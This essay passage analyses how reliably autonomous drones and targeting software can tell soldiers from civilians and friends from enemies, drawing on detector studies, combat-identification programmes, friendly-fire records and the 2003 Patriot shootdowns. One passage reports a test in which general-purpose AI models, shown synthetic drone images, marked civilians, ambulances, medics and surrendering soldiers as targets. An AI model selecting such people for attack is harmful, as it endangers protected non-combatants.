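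The results were poor. From the air, the best detector reached an average precision of 27 per cent for people and vehicles together. On small objects seen from the air, no detector passed 10 per cent on a stricter version of the score that also rewards drawing the box accurately. That version can be harsh, as some detectors lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter for deciding whether a tank was there.

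But the detectors did best at finding people who appeared large in the picture, at more than about 96 by 96 pixels. This was the only task on which any of them passed 60 per cent on the stricter score. Civilian photographs contain many people at close range and few tanks. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and Bhattacharyya, 2026) likewise found that a small detector caught nearly everyone from a drone flying at 16 to 25 metres. Recognising the human form is evidently not too difficult for software, provided there are enough pixels.

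The argument from size is weaker for small attack drones, because they fly up to their targets and eventually get as many pixels as they need. Time becomes the limit instead. At 60 kilometres an hour, the reported speed of the Russian V2U, a drone covers the last 390 metres in about 23 seconds. With a wide-angle camera ten times coarser than the one in the example above, it could identify a person only from 39 metres, a little over two seconds before impact. Before then, the drone would have had to choose which distant speck to fly towards.

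### When the battlefield differs from the training images

A detector's test score describes its performance only on the images used in the test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI performance can decline rapidly in conditions outside the training data, even when a human would expect the change to be irrelevant. Engineers call this brittleness. The paper's example is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

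Venkat and Anjali measured how much worse a detector becomes at finding people in scenes it has not seen before. They used a public set of thermal drone images whose standard training and test sets include frames from the same recordings. Frames shot seconds apart are almost identical, so a detector can do well in the test partly because it has already seen the scene. With the standard division, their own small detector found 32.7 per cent of the people. When they tested it on recordings kept entirely out of the training data, it found 12.3 per cent and raised more false alarms. They call the comparison exploratory because they chose one of the detector's settings using some of the test images. The true loss may therefore be somewhat different, but that choice is unlikely to account for a fall of more than half.

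The rate of false alarms also changed from place to place. Venkat and Anjali trained a stronger, widely used detector on images from mountain searches and set its threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms per picture. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. An army that tested a weapon on its own training ground and then used it elsewhere would face the same risk, and might not notice the extra false alarms if no operator was watching.

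One remedy in the same paper was to send the 16 most promising fragments of each picture to a larger model on the ground. This raised the share of people found from 45 to 54 per cent without a clear change in false alarms. But it requires a working radio link, and a main reason armies give for wanting autonomy is that they may not have one.

Detectors that do well in tests can fail in a real search. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84 per cent of the people in a standard set of mountain pictures, but in the search frames it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

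War is likely to be worse in this respect, because soldiers, unlike the people searchers look for, try not to be found. They change their camouflage with the season and hang up decoys, and shelling can turn a wood into a field of stumps within a week. An army with plenty of footage from its own front can retrain its models, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial. Retraining helps with changes that have already happened, but less with those an enemy makes later, perhaps after examining a captured drone.

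### Why a rifle or a uniform does not settle a person's status

Even if all these problems were solved and the software could identify a man's appearance perfectly, down to the make of his rifle, it still could not determine whether it may attack him. The most detailed step in Self and colleagues' scheme distinguishes an M16 from an AK-47 and a French uniform from a Chinese one. But they say that none of their steps confirms a person's allegiance, and that the question of whether someone is a combatant "does not fit into the simple hierarchical structure". An observer has to weigh clothes, objects and posture together, along with what he knows of the situation.

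Carrying a rifle is an unreliable sign that someone is a lawful target. Police officers, guards, hunters and farmers carry rifles without taking part in a war, while a soldier who has put his rifle down to dig or sleep can still lawfully be attacked. Software that recognises soldiers by their weapons, as a Ukrainian adviser reportedly said Russia's can, would attack some armed people who are not taking part in the war and miss some soldiers who have put their weapons down.

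A uniform helps identify a soldier, since armies wear uniforms partly to distinguish themselves from civilians. But civilians in war zones often wear surplus military clothing because it is cheap and warm, and some fighters wear no uniform. Mud, a raincoat or a blanket can cover the markings. Someone in uniform may also be on the weapon's own side, a medic, or trying to surrender.

People rely on context to sort out such cases, and general-purpose AI models now have some ability to interpret a whole scene. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test of such models on a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The company, which evaluates AI models, built a three-dimensional scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera viewpoints in it. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules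 of War* (2026), 14 models took part. When they marked targets in the drone images, they often included civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, and Militarnyi reports that they also marked medical personnel.

The models were not purpose-built weapon systems, and most of the drone images were artificial. Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy or how the models would perform in a deployed weapon, so its test provides no error rate for a real drone. It is also unclear whether a model that marked a surrendering soldier had failed to detect his raised hands or had detected them and marked him anyway. Better cameras would help only with the first problem.

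The reliability of even a very good classifier would depend heavily on where an army used it. Suppose that software correctly identified 95 per cent of soldiers and 95 per cent of civilians. In a village with 20 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, it would mark 19 of the soldiers and 50 of the civilians as soldiers, so most of the people it marked would be civilians. In a trench that only soldiers enter, the same software would almost never mark a civilian.

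The users of Kokhanovskyy's drones near Bakhmut seem to have relied on this when they treated the whole search area as hostile. That judgement can be right when the drones take off and wrong ten minutes later if a family tries to leave or a friendly patrol gets lost.

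## Telling friendly soldiers from enemy soldiers

A weapon that is good at finding soldiers will also find those on its own side. Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected person or object is friend, enemy or neither. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), soldiers do this by combining general knowledge of where friendly and enemy units ought to be with whatever they can see or measure of the particular target. Rules of engagement cover doubtful cases, for instance by requiring soldiers to presume that a target is friendly until it proves hostile, or the reverse.

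The Office, which advised the US Congress, cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when forces either knew exactly where all their own units were or could identify every target without error. Real armies have imperfect information of both kinds, and it is weakest for people on foot.

In cooperative identification, a friendly soldier helps others recognize him by wearing a marker, answering a signal or reporting his position. These methods can show that someone is a friend, but not that he is an enemy. The Office expected most soldiers to hesitate before firing on a target merely because it had failed to reply. Someone has to decide before launch what an autonomous weapon will do when it gets no reply.

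### Markers and lights

During the First World War, armies tried sewing mirrors onto the backs of trench coats so that friendly aircraft could recognise the men below. In the Gulf War of 1991, US forces had the Budd Light, a small battery-powered lamp whose infrared flashes are invisible to the naked eye but easy to see through night-vision goggles.

Such a marker is light and uses little power, but it may reveal the wearer's position to the enemy. By 1993, anyone could buy a night-vision device by mail for about $1,000 and use it to see a Budd Light. Another lamp of the period had a shroud that hid it from the ground but not from above, which was safe because Iraq had no aircraft over the battlefield. In Ukraine, both sides' drones watch the front constantly, so enemy drones could also see a lamp that was visible to friendly ones.

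A marker also works only with the right sensor. The Budd Light does not show up in the thermal sights that US armoured vehicles use for aiming, and a drone that carried only a thermal camera would miss it too. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment listed proposals for uniforms that reflect particular wavelengths or glow under a particular laser. These might be harder for an enemy to notice or copy than a lamp built from shop-bought parts, but they were only ideas at the time. Mud, a rucksack or a wounded soldier's own body can cover any marker.

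### Question and reply

Since the Second World War, aircraft have identified each other by radio. One sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the other returns a coded reply. In the 1990s the US Army began developing an infantry version, the Individual Combat Identification System (ICIDS). The *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2002) lists its parts as an eye-safe laser, a laser detector, a processor and a small radio.

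A soldier points his rifle at someone and triggers the laser, which sends a coded pulse. If the other person wears the equipment, his detector picks up the pulse and his radio broadcasts a reply in all directions. The first soldier then gets the answer "friend", or "unknown" if no valid reply arrives. The laser beam is narrow so that only the person in the sights responds. The pulse is coded because an enemy who could trigger replies might sweep a beam along a row of trees and find everyone hiding there.

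Every soldier, including those who never fire, has to carry a responder and keep it charged, because it protects the person wearing it. The responder sends a radio reply only after receiving a valid query, so it is silent most of the time, but a nearby enemy might still detect each reply.

Smoke, fog and dust can block the laser, and jamming can block the reply. Sandboxx describes radio interference over Ukraine so dense that it disrupts the jamming side's own drones. Jamming is also a main reason armies want autonomous weapons, so these weapons would tend to operate where friendly soldiers' replies are least likely to get through.

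An enemy who captures a working responder can pass as a friend until the army changes the codes. A Ukrainian squad did something similar with an ordinary radio north of Kharkiv in May 2024. The squad captured a Russian set, and a Russian-speaking Ukrainian soldier announced over it, "We're 1st Company". The Russians moved their fire away from the squad, which then nearly surrounded them, according to Euromaidan Press' *A fearless Ukrainian trooper posed as Russian, got close—and then opened fire* (2025).

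The more common danger is assuming that anyone who does not reply is an enemy, because civilians, allies without the device and friends whose batteries have died do not reply either. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, measured how much a reply helps and what happens when none comes. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up figures 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly figures, which differed only in camouflage pattern and stayed up for three or four seconds. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, and the view through the darkest pair was close to that at dusk. In most runs they could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

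When the device recognised every friend, the soldiers shot at none of the 180 friendly figures. With no device and the darkest goggles, they shot at 68 per cent of them. Kogler also tried a device that wrongly returned "unknown" for two of the five friends, and told the soldiers beforehand how unreliable it was. In good light they relied on their own eyes, and the faults made no significant difference. In poor light they relied on the device and shot at friends it had failed to recognise, though in the darkest goggles they still did better than with no device. Querying a target with the device took 1.9 seconds on average, but the soldiers then decided faster, so using it did not delay the first shot, which came after about 3.3 seconds with the device and 3.4 without.

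The result is encouraging for the principle, but the test included no civilians and nobody trying to surrender. When the perfect device returned "unknown", the figure was always an enemy, which would not be true in a war. The device was also simulated, with no real laser or radio. An earlier estimate put the real hardware's reliability near 99 per cent, but Kogler expected it to be much lower in the field because of flat batteries, combat damage and allies without transponders.

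*Combat ID Dismounted Soldier*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the army intended the system to complement a soldier's other ways of recognising a target and never be the only basis for firing, so an "unknown" result alone was not meant to justify shooting. An autonomous weapon could likewise use friendly replies only to rule out attacks on people who otherwise match its target profile. But if a friendly soldier's responder failed, their safety would depend entirely on the rest of the weapon's software.

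### Shared positions

A third method requires no exchange with the target. Each soldier's equipment calculates his position, usually from satellite signals, and sends it over a radio network. Before firing, a shooter compares the target's location with the latest reports. The Office of Technology Assessment described this for tanks and pointed out that a match is ambiguous. The positions might be accurate only to a few dozen metres, so the friend may be behind a nearby clump of trees while the vehicle in the sights is an enemy. Infantry fight much closer together than tanks, and when two men are in neighbouring rooms of a house, the reported position of one is almost no help in identifying the other.

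If no friendly soldier has reported from the spot, the target may be hostile, or it may be a friend whose report is late. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 90 metres in a minute. The British parliament's Committee of Public Accounts concluded in its *Twenty-First Report* (2007) that the "inevitable time-lag" in collating such data would limit its use for positively identifying targets. The network can also spread mistakes, because a unit that is lost without knowing it will report the wrong position to everyone else.

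The soldier has to carry a satellite receiver, a radio and enough batteries for both. He also has to transmit regularly, which gives an enemy more chances to locate him than a responder would, since a responder transmits only when queried. Jamming and buildings can block the satellite signals or the reports. A captured terminal is worse than a captured responder because, if it is still connected, it may show the enemy where everybody is.

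A weapon that flies without a radio link can carry only the positions known at launch. After ten minutes, a soldier on foot may be 900 metres from his last reported position. Shared positions are therefore most useful for a piloted or operator-supervised weapon, whose user can see the updates and call off an attack.

### Why infantry came last

By 1993, aircraft had used question-and-reply systems for half a century, but armies were only just developing them for land vehicles, and the US programmes for infantry were still at the planning stage. An aircraft has electrical power, room for antennas and no trees or walls around it to block signals. It is also so expensive that a transponder adds little to its price. Vehicles share some of these advantages. Most American victims of friendly fire in the Gulf War were in vehicles, so vehicle systems received funding first. Planners also expected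 these systems to benefit infantry, who usually work close to vehicles. By February 2002, the US Army put the total cost of its vehicle project at about $124 million and its infantry project at $31 million.

An infantry system has to reach far more users. FAS reported that the army planned to buy about 45,000 devices for its priority units and many more for everyone else. Its contractor finished 50 for testing, and in September 2001 the army ordered a first small production run. It cancelled the programme within about a year. The US Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2004) attributes the cancellation to the need to pay for other priorities and mentions no technical failure.

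The army moved the technology to Land Warrior, a set of computer, radio, satellite receiver and helmet display for infantry. Gourley (2004), in *Land Warrior Update*, reports that early prototypes demonstrated the laser and radio in a coalition trial. By then the army was also exploring position tracking as an alternative, including methods that would work in towns where satellite signals fail. But Land Warrior needed continuous communications to show soldiers where their comrades were, and trials in 2006 found communications problems, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). Nextgov's *Army kills $2B Land Warrior program* (2007) reports that the army announced in February 2007 that it was ending Land Warrior too, after spending $2 billion on it in ten years, though one brigade still prepared to take it to Iraq.

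The vehicle device got further, but cost was still a problem. In 2003 its manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed that the device could identify friendly vehicles more than three miles away in under a second, with over 98 per cent accuracy, according to Airforce Technology. In 2004, and again in its 2005 budget, the US Army was still looking for ways to make it cheaper. Britain wanted a compatible system, and the Committee of Public Accounts found that waiting for allies to decide had delayed the purchase by six years.

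NATO countries and their partners kept running trials. Defense One's *Blue force blues* (2008) dates the main coalition programme to 2001. The programme's 2005 exercise in Britain concentrated on ground forces identifying each other, but the next, in 2007, emphasised aircraft attacking ground targets, according to DefenceTalk. Companies also kept developing devices for infantry. Shephard Media's *Cubic DCID-TALON completes assessment* describes one from the American firm Cubic, which soldiers tested in Indiana in 2011 in rain and smoke and through trees and windows. It reportedly exceeded expectations, but good trial results don't guarantee adoption. The US Army had ordered the first production run of its own infantry system based on test results, then cancelled it.

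Motherboard has reported that many NATO countries use question-and-reply systems on soldiers or vehicles. For foot soldiers, armies have increasingly turned to sharing positions instead, but progress has been slow. The British Army tried a mapping application on a Samsung phone, but Savage reported in *UK Dismounted Situational Awareness programme delayed* that the army was still questioning the programme's requirements and had not approved the purchase.

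Ukraine, which built its systems during a war, also started by identifying machines rather than people. Its battlefield software, Delta, began as a digital map and later gained friend-or-foe identification and a tool for keeping drones out of each other's way, according to CSIS. Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* describes a separate system, launched in 2023, that distinguishes Ukrainian drones from Russian ones. It protects Ukrainian drones from soldiers on their own side, but does not help a soldier whom a friendly drone has spotted.

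### Uniforms and tape in Ukraine

Without electronic help, a soldier has to judge by appearance. This is unusually hard in Ukraine because many soldiers on both sides wear Multicam, a camouflage pattern of Western origin. Ukrainians adopted it largely because the fabric is lighter and lasts longer than their standard issue. In UNITED24 Media's *How Drone Warfare Is Forcing Ukraine to Rethink Military Uniforms*, a Ukrainian sergeant named Nick says, "The real issue now is IFF—identifying friend or foe," and adds that this is why soldiers put coloured tape on their arms.

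Tape is cheap and needs no battery, but anyone can wear it. Ukraine's 60th Mechanised Brigade said Russian soldiers had wrapped themselves in the yellow tape that Ukrainians use and tried to approach its positions during a three-day ceasefire, 112.ua reported. The brigade said the wrong shade of uniform gave them away, as did an old-fashioned rubber bandage in a pocket where a Ukrainian would have carried a modern tourniquet. Aerial reconnaissance had found the group, and drone operators killed them.

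If the account is right, people saw through the disguise by noticing small details that nobody would have thought to list in advance. Software might learn to recognise the tourniquet, but only if someone supplied examples, and the next group could carry the right one. Captain Yuriy Fedorenko, who commanded a Ukrainian drone battalion, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Russians dressed up in Ukrainian military uniforms* that his side has a procedure for identifying Russians in Ukrainian uniform. He would not disclose the procedure, but said telling them apart is always difficult and involves communication and tactics as well as appearance.

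Soldiers can mistake an enemy for a comrade even at close range. Euromaidan Press describes drone footage of a Ukrainian from the 425th Assault Regiment who joined two Russians, apparently passed for one of their own, and shot them from a few feet away. A Russian officer said that Ukrainian troops near the village of Shylivka, in Donetsk region, had mistaken Russian attackers for their own and suffered losses, Lenta.ru reported in November 2026. In June another Russian officer said that Ukrainian forces had killed their own men by mistake. Both claims came through Russian state news agencies and suit Russian propaganda, so they are weak evidence about those incidents. The Ukrainian accounts have the opposite bias but describe the same difficulty.

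Tape is hard to see from the air. The example camera in the previous section needed each pixel to cover no more than about 4 centimetres to identify a person. At that range, a band of tape 5 centimetres wide is little more than one pixel across, and the arm may be hidden behind the body. A thermal camera would not distinguish yellow tape from red because it registers heat. Software that treated everyone without visible friendly tape as an enemy would repeat the mistake of treating silence as a sign of hostility. Software that attacked only people wearing the enemy's colour would spare more friends but miss most enemies, who could also take the tape off.

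Imperfect software can still help a human shooter. Researchers in Toronto and at Canada's defence research agency gave soldiers in a simulator a rifle sight that drew boxes around possible targets, and told the soldiers how reliable the sight was. Motherboard reported that the soldiers detected more targets with the aid than without it. Greg Jamieson, one of the researchers, argued that such a system "doesn't have to be perfect", as long as a person still pulls the trigger and understands where the system goes wrong. An autonomous weapon removes that person, so his argument does not apply to it.

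### Treating an area as hostile

Armies can avoid much of this difficulty by treating everyone in a certain area as an enemy. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut were used this way, if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate. The software then only has to find people, or people and trucks, because the commander has already used knowledge of the front to judge whose forces are there.

Using location to tell friend from enemy is much older than drones, and in some places it works well. A tank commander parked behind the lines does not consider firing at the tanks around him, because he knows they are all friendly. Soldiers usually presume that a unit coming from enemy territory is hostile. Armies make these presumptions safer by using rivers and ridges as boundaries between units, since people are less likely to cross them by accident.

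The method fails when the two sides' positions are intermingled. Much of the front in Ukraine is a wide, mostly empty zone with small groups of infantry hidden underground, and the analyst Andrew Perpetua told Euromaidan Press that "there isn't a coherent front line". The soldier who ambushed the two Russians may have been in Boykovka, in an area that many observers believed Russia largely controlled. A Ukrainian weapon sent there to attack everyone would have treated him as a target.

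A patrol can also stray or take an unexpected route. *Avoiding Fratricide* recounts that in the Gulf War, American troops mistook some of their own armoured personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the crews had got lost and were driving across the direction of the advance. The vehicles themselves had not changed, but their location and direction fitted the enemy better.

An army can hit its own soldiers even when none of them are lost, because troops move. Kyiv Post reports that Russian artillery killed 27 Russian soldiers as they retreated from the village of Opytne in Donetsk region. An advance creates the same danger, and the more successful it is, the sooner friendly troops enter ground that the plan assigned to the enemy. Soldiers on motorcycles at 40 kilometres an hour could cover more than six kilometres during a ten-minute drone flight. A commander can allow for this with a wide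 safety margin and a short operating time, but the margin then excludes the ground just in front of his own troops, where they most need support during an attack.

Better image recognition would not correct a mistake about the area, because the weapon would be recognising people correctly and attacking them as instructed. Such mistakes are common. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the US Army classified 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination and 26 per cent to misidentified targets.

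### The same error rate in different places

Suppose a weapon also has software that tries to distinguish friends from enemies. The danger to its own side depends on the software's error rates and on the share of friends among the people the weapon encounters. Call that share *b*. Let *f* be the chance that the software marks a friend as an enemy, and *e* the chance that it marks an enemy as an enemy. Leaving civilians aside, the share of enemies is 1 − *b*.

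Of all the people it meets, the weapon attacks a fraction *fb* who are friends and a fraction *e*(1 − *b*) who are enemies. The share of friends among those attacked is therefore:

*fb* / (*fb* + *e*(1 − *b*))

The table uses *f* = 0.02 and *e* = 0.9, so the software mistakes one friend in 50 for an enemy and recognises nine enemies in ten. That would be very good performance when the two sides wear similar uniforms.

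| Share of friends among people met | Friends attacked per 1,000 people met | Enemies attacked per 1,000 people met | Share of friends among those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 810 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 90 | 16.7% |

The software is identical in all three rows. The last row has nine times as many friends as the first and a ninth as many enemies, so the numbers of each attacked change in the same proportions. The weapon goes from attacking one friend for every 405 enemies to attacking one for every five. To be as safe in the last row as in the first, it would have to mistake only about one friend in 4,000 for an enemy.

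A weapon that relies on the area alone does not distinguish between the sides, so *f* equals *e* and the formula reduces to *b*. If a tenth of the people in the area turn out to be friends, a tenth of those it attacks will be friends too. The software in the table would reduce that share to 0.25 per cent, so even an imperfect classifier is valuable when the commander is wrong about who is there.

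Cooperative identification would help most in the case shown in the last row. If every friend wore a responder that worked 60 per cent of the time, as in Kogler's degraded test, and a valid reply always stopped an attack, the share of friends among those attacked would fall from 16.7 to 7.4 per cent. If the responders worked 99 per cent of the time, it would fall to 0.2 per cent. These figures assume that the responder and the software fail independently, but smoke, for instance, could make both fail at once.

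The error rates would also vary in practice. Software tested on clean uniforms may do worse on muddy ones, and friendly soldiers are likely to be muddiest and least recognisable in close fighting, where *b* is also high. Errors may also cluster. If a battalion receives new rain jackets that resemble the enemy's, the software might mark most of the battalion as enemies. Every copy of the weapon would have the same fault, which would not show up in an average error rate of one in 50 across the whole army.

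No formula determines how many friendly deaths are tolerable. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that trying to eliminate friendly fire would probably be counterproductive, because rules strict enough to do so could lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevented. On that reasoning, a commander might accept the weapon in the table several kilometres beyond the front, where nearly everyone is an enemy. The same commander could reasonably forbid it during an assault or a withdrawal, or against a few infiltrators behind friendly lines. If there were ten infiltrators among 990 friendly soldiers, it would attack about nine infiltrators and 20 friendly soldiers.

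## The friendly-fire record of soldiers and of automated weapons

Soldiers hit their own side more often than armies long assumed. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons would change the rate of friendly fire has to compare those weapons with soldiers' record.

### How often soldiers hit their own side

In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Military writers had usually put friendly fire at about 2 per cent of casualties, so the figure came as a shock. The Office of Technology Assessment listed four possible reasons for the high share. Iraqi forces inflicted so few losses that each friendly-fire death made up a large part of the total. The war ended before American troops could gain much experience. American forces dominated the battlefield so completely that most of the rounds fired were their own. And American tank shells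 contained depleted uranium, which left a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could identify American fire.

The last reason is that the older figures were probably too low, if uranium traces exposed mistakes that investigators would have missed in 1944. The few careful surveys of earlier wars also suggest this. In New Georgia and Burma during the Second World War, James Hopkins, a battalion doctor, recorded the cause of every casualty's wounds and interviewed soldiers after the fighting. In Vietnam, US Army researchers counted deaths from four types of weapon, such as the Claymore mine, that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. Their figure is a minimum because it leaves out every other weapon. The research organisation CNA (2018), which analyses US military operations, attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to friendly fire.

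| Fighting | Americans counted | Share hit by their own side |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 dead | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 dead | 15% |
| Vietnam, 1967–68 | 500 dead | at least 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 148 dead | 24% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 109 casualties | 17% |

These samples are small and were not chosen to represent whole wars, but all of them show rates well above 2 per cent. The Office thought 15 to 20 per cent might be normal.

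Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in 1991, 28 of them in vehicles and seven on the ground. The 24 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often soldiers shoot comrades who are on foot. The jungle surveys from the 1940s are probably a better one, despite their age.

### When all the reports agree

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and hit two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

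The three reports agreed, but according to Ramos, nobody had established who the snipers and gunners had seen moving. The intercepts showed that enemies were near and led everyone to expect an attack, so a second sighting of the same movement probably added little to the first.

Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that a person must still make the decision because close combat on the ground requires judgement. His story supports the first claim better than the second, since a trained leader with elite troops, air support and good optics used his judgement and was wrong. The people around him were able to tell him so in a panicked radio call, which a drone flying without a radio link could not have received.

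Asking for more information doesn't always help either. Near Basra in March 2003, two American A-10 pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who replied that they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four, according to CNA.

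A tank gunner in the Gulf War had equally misleading information and avoided the mistake. According to radio reports, all the friendly vehicles were behind his unit, which had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks. Two more vehicles then appeared, moving in the same direction as the tanks. The gunner saw on his thermal sight that they had hot wheels, which are typical of American infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. Good recognition software might also have prevented the mistake if its designers had let the thermal image outweigh the radio reports.

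### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented friendly fire by a highly automated weapon involved aircraft. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within about ten days. Scharre (2016) describes both cases in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

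The first aircraft was a British Tornado, shot down in late March. The Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so might have been heading for the battery. An electronic query should have shown that the Tornado was friendly, but the identification system failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, and its operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew.

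The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had "performed very poorly" and that the same weakness had already appeared in many training exercises. An Army investigation criticised the Patriot crews' culture of "trusting the system without question". The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone.

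After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when a battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. Because it was in automatic-fire mode, this had the same effect as an order to fire. A few seconds later, the battery launched an interceptor that destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot.

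Accounts differ over what the radar had detected. According to Scharre, the apparent missile was a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor's seeker may then have locked onto the nearest aircraft. CNA reports that the software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An early-warning aircraft had already reported both jets as friendly, but nobody had matched its tracks with the Patriot's. The operator did not examine the track before giving the order.

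Accounts also differ on what the operator did. Lewis (2018) writes in *AI and Autonomy in War*, another CNA study, that the operator approved the aircraft as a target. If so, a person selected it, however carelessly. According to the other accounts, the Patriot was then working as an operator-supervised weapon, and its operator either did not know this or had forgotten.

Scharre reports that the army has since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, and that crews now train on similar scenarios so that they don't trust the display too readily. C-RAM, a later American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, has two separate safeguards. Its software blocks fire into a zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person has to verify each target.

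### What carries over to people as targets

The Patriots fired at 11 targets during the invasion, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their engagements. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so one aircraft was lost to a Patriot for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 batteries in the field, possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Even a very small chance of error at each encounter was enough to produce a few deaths.

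That arithmetic also applies to infantry. A drone searching near its own front line may see the same friendly platoon many times in a day, and each sighting is another chance to misidentify it as the enemy. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friends in each encounter would attack hundreds of them over millions of encounters, though a commander who hears those odds may think the weapon quite safe.

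Soldiers using weapons that target people would probably trust the display too, as the Patriot crews did. A soldier who has two seconds to approve a box labelled "enemy" is in much the same position as a Patriot operator, and may have less information to check the label against.

In other respects, it is easier to tell friend from enemy in the sky. Military aircraft carry transponders, follow planned routes and appear on several radars, while a soldier behind a wall usually has none of these. A Patriot crew can also switch off its battery, but nobody can recall a drone that has no communications link. On the other hand, people on foot move slowly enough that there is often time for a second look, and a small drone carries one small warhead, which limits the harm from a mistake. Because of these differences, the 18 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often autonomous anti-personnel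 weapons would hit friendly soldiers, and eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate even for Patriots.

### One fault in a hundred drones

A shared error is a fault present in every copy of a system. It can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of mistakes.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking friendly soldiers. If the drones fail independently, the expected number of such attacks is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Suppose instead that the drones have no individual faults but all run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that conditions that day will trigger a flaw that makes them all attack friendly soldiers. The expected number is again 0.01 × 100 = 1.

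| Attacks on friends | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| One to nine | 63% | 0 |
| Ten or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

With the shared fault, every case of "ten or more" is a case of 100. An army that looked only at the average would consider the two fleets equally safe, and on most days the second would look safer.

Statisticians describe the difference with the variance, which measures how widely results scatter around the average. For *n* drones that each have a chance *p* of failing, with a correlation *ρ* between any two drones' failures, the variance is:

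*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.01, this gives 0.99 when the failures are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 99 when they always coincide (*ρ* = 1).

Real fleets would fall somewhere in between, since some faults, such as a cracked lens, affect one drone and others affect all of them. Even if the chance of the shared fault were only 1 in 10,000, an attack by all 100 drones would be over a thousand times more likely than ten or more independent mistakes.

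Shared faults are also harder to find by testing. Flying 100 identical drones over the same field on the same afternoon tests the software in only one set of conditions. Testers would need about 300 failure-free trials in separate, representative conditions to be 95 per cent confident that a shared fault would appear in fewer than 1 per cent of conditions. An enemy would be looking for the conditions the testers had missed.

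Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", and argues that people are less prone to it because they err in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. That is true when soldiers decide separately, but armies often coordinate their decisions. In July 1944, American bombers attacking near Saint-Lô in Normandy released their bombs when the lead aircraft did. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that when a faulty rack on one lead bomber released early, the other 15 aircraft in the group dropped their bombs immediately, killing 25 American soldiers and wounding 131. The next day, crews were using smoke and dust as an aiming point, and wind blew it back over American lines. Successive waves of bombers followed it, and bombs that fell short that day killed 111 Americans.

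Human forces can also share errors, through their orders and procedures. But copies of the same software make the same decision by default, and in a fleet without radio links, no weapon can detect the first mistake and warn the rest.

### The case that machines would do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for machines, notably in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A robot does not get frightened, angry or tired. It also has no life to protect, so when it is unsure it can hold fire until it has better information. If robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers for these reasons, keeping them out of combat would lead to more deaths.

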